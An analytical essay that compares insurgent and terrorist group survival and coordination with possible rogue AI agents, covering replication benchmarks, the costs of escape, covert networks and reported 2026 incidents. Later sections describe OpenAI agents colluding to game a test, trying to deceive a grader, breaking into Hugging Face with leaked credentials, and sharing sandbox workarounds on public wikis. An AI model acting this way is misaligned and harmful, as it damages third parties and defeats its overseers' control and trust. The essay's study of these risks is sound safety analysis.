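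James Fearon and David Laitin reached a compatible conclusion from country-level statistics. Their 2003 article *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* examined 127 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999. Once they had accounted for income, ethnically or religiously diverse countries were no more prone to civil war than others. Poor countries were more prone to it, as were those with large populations, mountains, unstable governments or recent independence. Fearon and Laitin read low income mainly as a sign of weak police, armies and local administration, which allow a small band to grow. But poor recruits also give up less by joining a rebellion, and income figures alone cannot separate the two explanations. Because the study counts only conflicts that became wars, it is much stronger evidence about where groups grow than about where they form.

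### How many groups last a year

The best-known estimate of early failure is the political scientist David Rapoport's 1992 statement that "perhaps as many as 90 percent" of modern terrorist organisations "last less than a year." Dozens of later works repeated the estimate, although no global data set of terrorist groups existed when he made it. *Do 90 percent of terrorist groups last less than a year?* (Phillips, 2017) checked it against the eight largest data sets published since, which together cover 1968 to 2013. The share of groups that did not survive their first year ranged from 25 to 74 percent across the data sets and averaged 52 percent.

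First-year failure is between 25 and 28 percent in three of the data sets and between 59 and 74 percent in the other five, so none is close to the 52 percent average. The three low figures come from lists of about 600 groups each, which draw on records kept by the research organisation RAND. The three highest come from lists of more than 2,000 groups, all built on the Global Terrorism Database. Phillips suspects that the shorter lists miss small, short-lived groups, but the longer ones may count aliases, cells of larger organisations and even drug cartels as separate terrorist groups. Leaving out the three shorter lists raises the average to 68 percent.

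Rapoport's figure could still be roughly right for a wider population. A group normally enters these lists only after someone has linked it to an attack, so a group that police break up before its first attack isn't counted as a failure. Suppose 100 groups form, 32 of them are recorded, as in Lewis's African sample, and half of those 32 end within a year. If all the unrecorded groups also ended within a year, the failure rate for all 100 would be 84 percent. This calculation mixes rebels with terrorists and makes a pessimistic assumption about the unrecorded groups, but it shows that a failure rate of about 50 percent among recorded groups is compatible with a much higher rate among all groups that form.

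In the four data sets that Phillips checked, between 35 and 78 percent of the groups that survived their first year were gone before their tenth. Left-wing groups failed in their first year more often than ethnic or religious ones in all four data sets that recorded motives. In Phillips's own data, the rates were 33 percent for left-wing groups, 17 percent for religious groups and 12 percent for ethnic groups, though the gap between left-wing and ethnic groups was smaller in the other data sets. The lower failure rate of ethnic groups fits Lewis's account, because an ethnic movement starts among people who already talk to one another.

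### Why surviving groups speed up

Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks*, borrowed a formula from studies of factory output, the progress curve, and applied it to the deaths of coalition soldiers in Afghanistan and Iraq. They define a fatal day as one on which hostile action killed at least one coalition soldier in a province. If the first fatal day is number 0, the gap in days before the nth is

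τₙ = τ₁ × n⁻ᵇ

where τ₁ is the first gap and b sets how quickly the gaps shrink. When b is zero the pace is steady, and when it is negative the attacks slow down. Take a first gap of 124 days and a b of 0.5. Raising n to the power −0.5 means dividing by its square root, so the fourth gap is 124 ÷ 2, or 62 days, and the 25th is 124 ÷ 5, or about 25 days.

| Gap | b = 0 | b = 0.5 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
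| 1st | 124 days | 124 days | 124 days |
| 4th | 124 days | 62 days | 31 days |
| 12th | 124 days | 36 days | 10 days |
| 25th | 124 days | 25 days | 5 days |

The values of b for individual provinces were scattered around 0.5. Johnson and colleagues explain this with an arms race in which each side keeps adapting to the other. In their model, the insurgents' lead over the army changes one step at a time and is equally likely to rise or fall. After n steps, its typical distance from the starting point is proportional to √n. If the rate of fatal days is proportional to the lead, the gaps between them shrink as 1/√n, which gives a b of 0.5.

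They also found that provinces with a long first gap tended to have a larger b, and used this to forecast later fatal days from the first gap alone. The forecasts for Kandahar, Kabul and Farah were fairly close, sometimes years ahead. Some of that relationship may come from the fitting, though, because when provinces end up with similar gaps, a line that starts higher has to fall more steeply to reach them.

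About half the provinces had too few fatal days to plot. According to the theory, the army held the lead there, but leaving them out means that the curve describes only insurgencies that had already got going. The version that Johnson and colleagues published in *Science* later that year extended the pattern to terrorist groups worldwide. *The Red Queen Goes to War* (2011), a sharp reply on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, pointed out that the analysis of roadside bombs used 440 fatal attacks in Afghanistan, about 2 percent of the at least 21,000 bombs that had gone off or that troops had found there. The figure for Iraq was about 1.4 percent. The reply also objected that the model leaves out civilians, which is a serious omission if Lewis is right that they decide which groups survive.

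Clauset and Gleditsch (2009), in *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations*, explain the acceleration more simply, by the number of members. They examined 910 groups active between 1968 and 2008. The median time to the next attack was 124 days after a group's first attack, 35 days after its 12th and 21 days after its 25th. These medians are close to the b = 0.5 column above, but their own fit, which uses the whole spread of gaps instead of the medians, gives an exponent of about 1.

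An exponent of 1 follows if each cell takes a fixed time to prepare an attack and each attack attracts enough recruits to form a fixed number of new cells. The number of cells then grows in proportion to the number of attacks, and the gap between attacks shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of cells. Suppose a group starts with one cell, each cell needs 120 days to prepare an attack, and every attack adds one cell. After eleven attacks the group has twelve cells and attacks every ten days on average, although each cell still needs 120 days. Clauset and Gleditsch conclude that growth matters more than learning.

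Their evidence on membership is thinner than their evidence on timing. They had only experts' rough estimates of size, in bands such as 100 to 1,000 members, and could match these to attack records for just 80 groups. Their model put 59 percent of the groups in the right band, compared with 44 percent for always guessing the most common band. The medians may also fall partly because fast groups are more likely to reach a 25th attack. Fewer than a quarter of the groups got past ten attacks, and those that reached a twelfth typically took 4.4 years to do so.

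Larger or more experienced groups did not carry out deadlier individual attacks. Groups' first deadly attacks killed an average of 6.7 people, while deadly attacks by groups that had already carried out more than 100 killed an average of 5.1. Experienced groups kill more people in total because they attack more often.

Clauset and Gleditsch argued that terrorism cannot be mass-produced, because people have to conceive, plan and carry out each attack. They thought this would limit even terrorism by computer, at least "without advances in general artificial intelligence".

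### Copying instead of recruiting

A human group gains labour by recruiting people, while an AI agent could gain it by copying itself. In an early study, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues called the necessary abilities "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning acquiring resources, making copies and coping with new problems. Several of them later worked at METR, which published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* in November 2024. That piece treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a threat in their own right.

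*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI companies have since given replication less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic's policy originally made replication a trigger for stricter safeguards. The company downgraded it to a checkpoint in 2024 and removed it from the policy's safeguard thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it into a research category, so it no longer holds up a model's release. Models became much better at replicating over the same period.

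The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built the main set of tests, *RepliBench* (2025). It divides replication into four abilities: obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), obtaining money or computing power, installing the model on new machines, and keeping access to them. Its 20 families of tasks run in closed environments with simulated versions of outside services wherever possible. The best model scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 families, and on the hardest versions of nine.

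Those scores count a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten tries. If the tries were independent, a model that succeeds on 7 percent of single tries would pass about half the time. Such a generous score suits only an agent that can retry freely. Models handled cloud providers' websites well, but they all failed the test that required passing an identity check, and they struggled to set up copies that would keep running. The accompanying paper, *RepliBench*, concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication at the time but were improving rapidly.

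AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) tracks progress on 11 of the 20 task families. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, while two models available by summer 2025 succeeded more than 60 percent. Models were still weakest at the later stages, installing copies and keeping them running, and AISI judged that the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. AISI had also never seen a model try to replicate without being prompted.

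RepliBench tests the parts separately, so a model could pass every part and still fail at the whole. Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the whole sequence. They told a model to break into a server they had prepared and install a copy of an AI model there. A run counted as a success only if the copy responded to queries.

| Model | Released | Success, leaving out refusals | Success, all runs |
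|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% | 15% |

The models in the table copied an open-weight model because they have no access to their own weights. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a single data-centre graphics processor (GPU), copied itself in 33 percent of the runs it did not refuse. In a separate demonstration, it spread from one machine to three others, on three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Refusals offer little protection with open-weight models, because users can remove the training that makes the models refuse.

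The conditions were easy because each server had one deliberate weakness and no defences, and the researchers told the model where to find it. Few servers on the internet have the hardware to run a capable model, and Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory is probably finding ones that an agent could reach and break into. Their results are therefore strong evidence that models can install working copies of an AI system, but weak evidence about how long a population of copies would last. The success rates are already out of date because better models have since appeared.

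Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, observes that a model that copies its own file exactly produces no variation and so cannot evolve. He also tested models that write a program to train their offspring, a process in which copying errors supply variation. This worked for tiny models of up to about 1.2 million parameters, which improved under selection. Hintze judges that reproduction by teaching offspring is technically and economically out of reach for large models for now. An agent that copies itself exactly can still adapt by keeping notes, writing itself better tools or switching to a newer model.

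### How large could the population become?

A well-known argument for expecting very large numbers of AI copies is that training a model takes far more computing than running it. Suppose that training a system with human-level skills takes 10³⁰ operations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The machines that trained it could then supply 10¹⁶ seconds of work in the time training took, enough for about 300 million copies to work for a year. That is around 6 percent of the world's working-age population. If these copies coordinated against people, they could be a threat even if none were cleverer than a person. They might also earn money and rent more machines.

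The calculation is sound on its assumptions, but the machines involved belong to the developer. If companies run hundreds of millions of copies themselves, the AI doesn't need to acquire machines to reach those numbers, and the important question is whether the copies would act together. An escaped agent, however, has to pay for or steal every machine it uses.

Air and colleagues put the price of renting the single GPU that runs the smaller Qwen model at $1 to $2 an hour, and the pair of faster GPUs that runs a larger Qwen model at $5 to $8. At the middle of each range, a year's rental costs about $13,000 for the single GPU and $57,000 for the pair.

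| Income per year, all spent on rent | Small-model machines | Larger-model machines |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 76 | 18 |
| $100 million | 7,600 | 1,800 |
| $10 billion | 760,000 | 180,000 |

One machine can run several copies at once, though each would work more slowly, so there could be many more agents than machines. Even so, an escaped population would need the income of a large company to approach the numbers in the argument. Stolen computing is free, but its owner may notice the loss. Hintze thinks current models are so large that covert spread would be easy to detect, although better hardware and algorithms could change that.

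Earning an income is also harder than the models' abilities suggest, because anyone with a bank account and a company name can legally run the same open-weight model and sell the same work. This competition pushes the price of the work down towards the cost of computing. Suppose an agent pays $36 a day to rent its machine and needs a month's rent, $1,080, in reserve before it starts a second one. If it earns $72 a day, saving that much takes 30 days. If competition cuts its earnings to $40 a day, it takes 270 days, and its model may be out of date by then. An agent could avoid competing with lawful businesses by turning to crime, but its victims would have a reason to report it.

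An escaped agent would probably also run on a weaker model than its opponents use. AISI estimated in December 2025 that open-weight models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Agents running on open-weight models would therefore face companies and governments with better systems, while an agent that used the best closed model would first have to copy the model's weights out and then find hardware able to run it. This lag only delays the danger, because abilities found in the best closed models are likely to reach open-weight models within a year, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

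*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario set from mid-2026 onwards, forecast about 100,000 rogue AI instances operating worldwide by November 2026, a date that has now passed. If each instance needed its own small machine, renting them would cost roughly $1.3 billion a year. No such population is publicly known, and Sourbut still described full escape as hypothetical in October 2026. A hidden population would be missing from the record, as Lewis's early failures were, but one that large, which causes widespread crime and disruption in the scenario, would be hard to overlook.

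### Early failure among AI agents

An AI agent largely avoids the main danger in Lewis's account, that a neighbour will reveal the group, because no villagers see it arrive. It also has no members who get hungry, lose faith or go home. But the records of cloud providers, payment companies and the owners of hijacked machines could expose it, and it has no equivalent of an ethnic network that might keep its secret. How well states can use those records to find and shut down hidden agents is a separate question.

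Fearon and Laitin's result is also of little help to an agent. Weak states shelter insurgents because police and soldiers seldom reach the countryside, but these states also tend to have few data centres and unreliable electricity. Most of the world's advanced computing hardware is in states that can police it, so an agent that needs a lot of computing has to run where the state is strong, though a small model on cheap hardware is less restricted.

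Anything that spreads by copying is at risk of dying out early, while there are few copies, and starting with more copies can make it much more likely to survive. Suppose each copy leaves an average of m surviving successors before it shuts down. If m is below 1, the population dies out however quickly it copies itself. If m is 1.2, the population grows on average, but chance can still end it while it is small. Under the usual assumption that successors arise independently at random (a Poisson distribution), a lineage that starts from one copy dies out about 69 percent of the time. With ten separate lineages, the chance that all die out is only about 2 percent.

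An agent could start with many copies in many places, while a human conspiracy can seldom start ten times over. But the 2 percent figure assumes that the lineages fail independently. If they share a model and a provider, the chance of extinction could be close to that for a single lineage. The laboratory success rates are not enough to determine m, because they leave out both the search for suitable machines and the rate at which defenders remove copies.

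A misaligned agent would also lack the feedback that Clauset and Gleditsch describe, in which human groups grow partly because attacks bring publicity and publicity brings recruits. An attack would mainly alert the people looking for the agent. The agent's growth depends on income, so it could grow without attacking anyone. A state that judges a new adversary by how often it attacks, as in the progress curve, would have no early warning of an agent that grew this way.

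When a human group misuses AI, the loop remains because the group still wants attention and members, but each member can do more work. If software takes over much of the planning, the number of attacks need no longer rise and fall with membership, at least for cyberattacks. Physical attacks still require people to carry them out, so the limit that Clauset and Gleditsch found would weaken but not disappear.

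A rebel group that survives five years has usually gained experience and contacts, but an AI agent still running on a five-year-old model would be far less capable than the systems looking for it and those competing for its income. The agent could keep up by moving to a newer model instead of copying itself exactly, but the new model might not share its aims.

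## Coordinating in secret

A hidden group that survives its first months still has to coordinate, whether its members are people or copies of a model. Members need messages, meetings and records to do so, and the state may find any of these. Members who never contact one another are hard to detect, but they can't carry out a plan that needs more than one of them. Researchers call this the trade-off between security and efficiency, where efficiency means how well the members can coordinate.

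### Why covert groups keep accounts

In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, who then led Egyptian Islamic Jihad and later led al-Qaeda, wrote to a cell in Yemen to question its expenses, including the purchase of a new fax machine when it already had two. The letter is public because, after the Taliban fled Kabul in 2001, an American reporter bought a computer that al-Qaeda had used there.

Jacob Shapiro's *The Terrorist's Dilemma* (2013) explains why leaders put such things in writing. The people who carry out attacks rarely want exactly what their leaders want. Some are more violent than the leaders think wise, and some spend the group's money on themselves. Leaders who cannot watch their members in person ask for receipts and reports, which become evidence if the police find them. Shapiro expects leaders to accept that risk when their political aims depend on keeping violence within limits, or when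 members' aims differ widely from their own. He expects them to loosen control when pressure from the state makes communication more dangerous.

Al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq suffered serious harm from keeping written records. In 2007 American forces near the town of Sinjar captured nearly 700 personnel records of foreign fighters, many of which gave the recruit's home town and the person who had arranged the journey. The Provisional IRA also lost a sensitive document in 1977, when Irish police arrested its chief of staff and found a report proposing that the group reorganise into small cells for better security.

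These examples come from groups whose records were captured. Researchers have little evidence about groups that kept no records or hid them well. The captured files therefore show that even cautious leaders often want records, but not how many groups manage without them.

### How exposure adds up

Suppose that the state has the same probability p of discovering each of a group's n contacts, and that each discovery is independent of the others. The chance that it discovers at least one is

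1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each contact carries a 1 percent risk of exposure, the total risk is about 10 percent after ten contacts, 63 percent after 100 and 99 percent after 500. A group that cuts the risk per contact to 0.1 percent can make 1,000 contacts before its total risk reaches 63 percent. A risk per contact that hardly matters in one plot can therefore make exposure likely over a long campaign.

In practice, discoveries are rarely independent. A tapped telephone exposes every call made on it, so the chance of discovering any message is lower than the formula gives, but a discovery exposes far more of them. The formula also covers only discovery, and someone still has to recognise what the message means and act on it.

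The number of contacts depends on who talks to whom. Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers (2009), in *The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks*, gave each possible network two scores. One measures how few steps separate the members, and the other how much of the group stays hidden when the state catches one of them. They treated the choice of network as a bargain between the two aims, and looked for the network with the highest product of the scores. With ten people and invented risks, the two extreme cases look like this:

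| | Everyone in contact with everyone | Everyone in contact with one organiser only |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts | 45 | 9 |
| Chance of at least one discovery, at 1% each | 36% | 9% |
| Average steps between two members | 1 | 1.8 |
| Average number exposed if the state catches one member at random and traces all that member's contacts | 10 | 2.8 |

Lindelauf and colleagues found that one of these two extremes was always best when every member was equally likely to be caught. The fully connected network was best if the state seldom noticed communication, and the network with a single organiser was best if it often did. However, although catching one member of the single-organiser network exposes 2.8 people on average, catching the organiser exposes all ten. When well-connected members were more likely to be caught in the model, the best networks looked more like linked cells.

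The model leaves out how groups form. Most covert networks have no designer and tend to grow out of friendships and families. The model also treats the importance of both aims as fixed, although how much a group values speed depends on what it is trying to do.

*The efficiency/security trade-off in criminal networks* (Morselli, Giguère and Petit, 2007) compares a Montreal drug-smuggling network with the network behind the attacks of 11 September 2001. Smugglers need a steady income, so they act often and communicate a lot, and their network had a busy core. The hijackers were preparing a single operation and could wait, so they communicated less and their network was sparser. According to Valdis Krebs, who drew the map of the hijackers that the study used, the 19 men were on average 4.75 steps apart, and a few meetings temporarily cut this to 2.79.

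The comparison rests on one network of each type. Police listened to the smugglers' telephones for about two years, while Krebs relied on newspaper reports published after the attacks, so the hijackers may have communicated more than reporters learned. But the proposed cause, how soon the group needs results, is plausible and doesn't depend on the members being human.

### Movements without leaders

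A movement can avoid most of these contacts by having no organisation. Louis Beam, a Ku Klux Klan organiser, popularised the term "leaderless resistance" in a 1983 essay for a movement in which individuals and tiny groups act on shared beliefs without orders. Such a movement has no headquarters or membership list, so the police have little to capture.

Radical environmentalists provide some of the best evidence on what a movement gains by being leaderless. Paul Joosse (2007) argued that the Earth Liberation Front (ELF) could include people with incompatible beliefs because it had no programme for them to quarrel over. An FBI official told the US Senate in 2005 that animal rights and environmental extremists had claimed more than 1,200 crimes in the United States since 1990. Most were minor, and the movements did not come close to achieving their aims. The Family, the cell behind several of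 the ELF's most expensive fires, was not leaderless in practice. Its roughly 20 members held planning meetings, and it collapsed after one of them began working with the FBI.

*Assessing the Dangers of Illicit Networks* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones, 2008) argues that such limits are general. Loose networks share information poorly, duplicate work, and find it hard to grow without admitting people whom existing members have no reason to trust. They also struggle to restrain their members. In 2005 Zawahiri wrote to Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, who led al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq, urging him to stop publicising the killing of hostages and to reconsider attacks on Shia civilians, because both alienated Muslims. Zarqawi continued his campaign against Shia civilians until his death the following year. American forces intercepted the letter and published it, which exposed the disagreement.

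Indiscipline matters most when a group is trying to coerce a government, because the government has little reason to make a concession if nobody in the group can call off the attacks. A leaderless movement can cause disruption for decades, but it can't govern territory and has no one to sign an agreement.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Until 2026, nearly all the evidence on secret coordination concerned people. That July, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents that were supposed to work separately cooperated and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. The most detailed account of their behavior is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. OpenAI published its own technical report the same day.

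OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well models can attack software, with some of its usual safeguards off. Most of the agents in the attack ran on an experimental model that OpenAI had not meant to release, and about 5 percent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, already public. Each agent had its own task, but some tasks were impossible. OpenAI later reported that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

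Agents stuck on such tasks began looking for ways to cheat and found that they could leave notes for one another on an internal service they all used. One agent posted a request for help on the evening of 8 July. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had taken part and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents all wanted to pass tasks they couldn't solve. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the answers the test asked for. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would read the record of their work and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. Most of what they did next was an attempt to deceive that grader. As far as METR and Redwood Research could tell, OpenAI wasn't using such a grader, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

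About ten hours after the first post, an agent with the same task as the board's founder arrived with a much larger computing budget. The founder, which had less time left, handed over its notes. The newcomer then sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while the newcomer was active. The agents that received them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents sampled at random, nine had received work that originated with the newcomer.

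Some agents also ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the others. The coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer, and other agents pressured those that hesitated. METR and Redwood Research saw little sign of free-riding, which is a chronic problem in human groups.

Their coordination was often poor, though. Agents invented rules for claiming a task, putting work on hold and vetoing a plan, but sometimes ignored them. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did. Another agent's instructions to wait did not stop someone from overwriting shared work. On 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted action. Some agents then began adding cryptographic signatures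 to prove who had written a message, but only 19 had posted the necessary keys by the end of that day, and at least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

The agents' search for information about the grader led to the attack on Hugging Face. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet and shared them, and early the next day it found a way to extract data from the company's servers. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during this period took part, and hundreds dropped other work to do so. According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level control of one cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They found nothing that helped them deceive the grader.

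Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all the attack's main coordinators. METR and Redwood Research think an outside process probably ended their runs. Work on Hugging Face fell sharply, partly because these agents had stopped and partly because the work had produced little of use. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

### How OpenAI found out

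OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop the agents. In late May, an internal team saw some of them using a message board. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and an improvised message board. The advice was that the test did not need to stop. In early July, the agents' traffic overloaded the service they were using. OpenAI took the service offline, replaced it with a clean copy and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents were exchanging messages again the next day.

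Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July but did not know who was responsible. Three days later, OpenAI's monitoring detected suspicious activity on OpenAI's systems. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face about them. On 20 July they learned that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the break-in. OpenAI has since introduced monitoring that reads the reasoning that models write out as they work. It believes this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

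The agents' contacts were discovered at least twice before the attack, but this changed little because nobody in charge understood what the discoveries meant. With 70,000 messages, even a 1 in 10,000 chance of discovery per message would have made at least one discovery almost certain. METR and Redwood Research found that the agents often reasoned about how to get past automated checks, but found only rare and weak signs that they tried to avoid being noticed by people.

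The record of this conspiracy is far more complete than that of any human one. The investigators had almost the whole message board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. However, they had only six days at OpenAI's offices and far too much text to read, so they relied on AI agents to analyse it. These analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators caught the analysts making mistakes and often adopting the viewpoint of the agents they were studying, so they think the summaries may exaggerate how well the attackers coordinated. About 7 percent of the transcripts also contained small false entries that agents had inserted while experimenting with ways to fool the grader.

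### The German wiki

In September 2026, Sydney Von Arx and colleagues reported another incident of this kind in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. AI agents had reportedly written about 18,000 posts on public websites, most of them on DSEwiki, a German programming wiki that had received 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's, and the company confirmed that its agents had used wikis as message boards (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026).

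These agents had to look up facts on the web under time pressure. They were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it. They used the wiki to pool answers and share ways around their restrictions. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that agents gave themselves 3,700 different names over six weeks, although one agent may have used several names. Von Arx and colleagues think this group was probably separate from the one that attacked Hugging Face.

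The first posts appeared on 24 May. According to a timeline by the software developer Simon Willison, a volunteer moderator noticed them on 2 June and removed them as spam. The agents returned and made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. When they noticed that someone was deleting their pages, they made backups. Visits from internet addresses linked to OpenAI began on 21 June, and the posts stopped almost completely the next day, so Von Arx and colleagues infer that OpenAI intervened.

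OpenAI did not tell the public. Stan (2026), in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*, points out that outside researchers found the posts by searching the open web. After they published their findings, others searched and found more. Fortune (2026) reported traces on at least 12 more websites, including nearly 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a schoolteacher. Most of the agents' activity had been publicly visible for months, but people could recognise it only once they knew what to look for.

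### Teams that need not hide

Authorised teams of agents have no reason for secrecy, so they don't have to trade efficiency for security. For example, if a company sets dozens of agents to write a computer-checked proof of a difficult theorem, the agents can keep full records and pass work to one another freely.

A project like this is close to the best case for coordination. A proof divides into many small statements, and a program can check each one, so a bad contribution does little damage. An operation against a state has few such checks. Agents would often learn that a step had failed only when they lost access, and by then the government would know too.

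Some members of an authorised team of AI agents can also form a coalition to pursue a goal of their own. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies such coalitions and measures collusion by regret, the gap between what the whole team achieved and what it could have achieved if everyone had cooperated. If a team could have saved a company $100,000 but saved $80,000, the regret is $20,000, whatever the agents wrote to one another. A measure like this could reveal a problem even if the messages look innocent, but only when the observer knows how well an honest team would have done. It also can't distinguish collusion from incompetence unless there is an honest team for comparison.

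### How copies change the trade-off

The leaders Shapiro describes keep records because their followers' aims differ from their own. That reason is weaker among copies of one model. The agents on OpenAI's message board worked for one another without pay or threats, and most joined the attack soon after reading about it. Members of a 700-person human plot would have to worry constantly about informers, but none of these agents reported the attack. A search of the transcripts found between three and six that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

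Copies of a model may not always be this loyal to each other. These agents had nearly identical goals because they were all taking the same test. OpenAI also trains its models to work with other agents through an approved tool, and it found that training had sometimes rewarded them for cooperating through improvised channels. That habit could be weaker in a model trained differently. Even in this case, one agent refused to join the attack because it judged the activity malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this social engineering, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it.

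Copies may also need fewer messages, which would lower n in the formula. Because they reason in the same way, they may settle on the same meeting place or signal without having to agree in advance the way people do. Two agents on the board independently invented personal mailboxes about five hours apart, and agents had set up an earlier message board five hours before the main one. A defender with access to the same model could run it to see what the copies are likely to choose.

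Agents that reason alike make the same mistakes. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat a grader that apparently didn't exist, when submitting their answers and stopping would have worked. Someone in a human group of that size might have suggested trying it. A state that uses the same model to watch for hostile agents could also share their mistake, if their reasoning persuades the model. METR and Redwood Research ran into a mild form of this problem with their own analysis agents.

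Copies become less interchangeable during an operation because each builds up its own notes and contacts, even though they share the same parameters. When the coordinators stopped on 12 July, the remaining agents had the same abilities but not the coordinators' overview. The board's founder had avoided that loss three days earlier by writing everything down and handing its files to a successor. To survive the loss of its organisers, a group needs records, but those records also help whoever finds them. Zawahiri accepted much the same trade-off with his accounts.

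When AI agents run on a developer's own machines, the developer may hold every message, command and line of reasoning in a form that software can search. That is more than police usually have on a human conspiracy. But if an agent runs an open-weight model on rented or stolen hardware, the state sees only what the providers and victims can see, which is much less.

### How much the incidents show

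Neither case is close to a campaign against a state. OpenAI supplied the computers, the electricity and the shared service, so the agents never had to earn money or find somewhere to run. The Hugging Face attack lasted about three days, and the agents were trying to pass a test. They also worked under unusual conditions. When OpenAI gave models the instructions and software that its customers use, it found that their tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold.

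More importantly, the agents faced almost no opposition. Covert groups struggle to coordinate mainly because someone is hunting them, but these agents operated for weeks among people who did not notice them or did not see why they mattered. We can infer little from their success about whether they could have kept working together while a security service deleted their messages, posted false ones and shut down their machines. The board would have been easy to disrupt, since a single accidental impersonation triggered an unwanted action. Nearly all the traffic went through one place, so anyone who found it could read almost everything. The network was fully connected, which in Lindelauf and colleagues' model makes sense only when the state isn't paying attention.

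One of the investigators nonetheless called the attack "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence, and said it might be the last one. The strongest support for that view is how easily the coordination resumed. OpenAI erased the first message board on 6 July, and agents had built another within about two days. Some of the agents that later found the second board adopted signatures earlier ones had invented. On 19 July, agents running on a different experimental model came across material the attackers had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to OpenAI's systems. None of these agents had planned to continue the others' work, and no leader recruited or directed them. They found the earlier work, understood it and carried on. Leaderless human movements also pass on beliefs without direct coordination, but they have rarely been able to pass on working access to their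 opponent's systems.

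## Recruiting and directing human proxies

An AI agent without a body still needs people for most physical tasks. The agents that broke into Hugging Face worked together readily, partly because they were nearly identical and had the same goal. A person whom an agent pays, persuades or deceives has separate aims, and can stop at any moment or go to the police. What an agent can do in the physical world therefore depends on how well it can control such people, a problem that armed groups and their foreign sponsors have never fully solved.

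The principal-agent problem has two parts. An employer can't be sure what sort of person they are hiring, and can't see afterwards whether that person is doing the work. Ordinary employers rely on references, supervision and the courts, but someone who hires an arsonist can't sue if the arson fails.

A simple inequality shows who is likely to accept criminal work for money. Leaving out the effort involved, a person takes the job if

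q × w > r × L

Here w is the promised payment, q is the recruit's estimate of the chance of being paid, r is their estimate of the chance of being caught, and L is the loss they would suffer if caught. Suppose a stranger promises €10,000 and the recruit thinks there is an even chance of being paid. The offer is then worth €5,000. If the recruit would give €200,000 to avoid prison, the job is worth taking only if they think the risk of arrest is below 2.5 percent, which few careful people would believe. Those who accept have often misjudged the risk or are desperate for money, and others plan to keep an advance and do nothing. Recruits who work for little money therefore tend to be unreliable even before anyone tries to supervise them.

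### Money, commitment and informers

Someone who believes in a cause gets something from the act besides payment. Jeremy Weinstein's *Inside Rebellion* (2007) bases a theory of rebel behaviour on the difference between such believers and people who act for payment, using cases from Uganda, Mozambique and Peru. Rebel groups that have money from the start can offer immediate rewards and attract people who want them. Groups without money have to rely on promises and existing social ties, so their recruits are mostly willing to wait. Uganda's National Resistance Army began in 1981 with a few dozen men and little money, kept fairly strict discipline and took the capital in 1986. Renamo in Mozambique, which Rhodesia's intelligence service set up and South Africa later financed, became notorious for looting and atrocities.

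Weinstein and Macartan Humphreys also surveyed 1,043 former fighters in Sierra Leone. Units that recruited with material rewards abused civilians more, as did units that were ethnically mixed or seldom punished indiscipline. However, most fighters from the main rebel group said it had abducted them, so neither money nor belief explains why they joined.

Colombia's FARC does not fit Weinstein's argument well. It earned large sums from the drug trade but did not pay its fighters wages, and the political scientist Francisco Gutiérrez Sanín has argued that it remained a disciplined army. The FARC trained its members, kept them together in camps and punished them severely, which prevented the money from ruining its discipline. A handler who deals with recruits only online can do none of these things.

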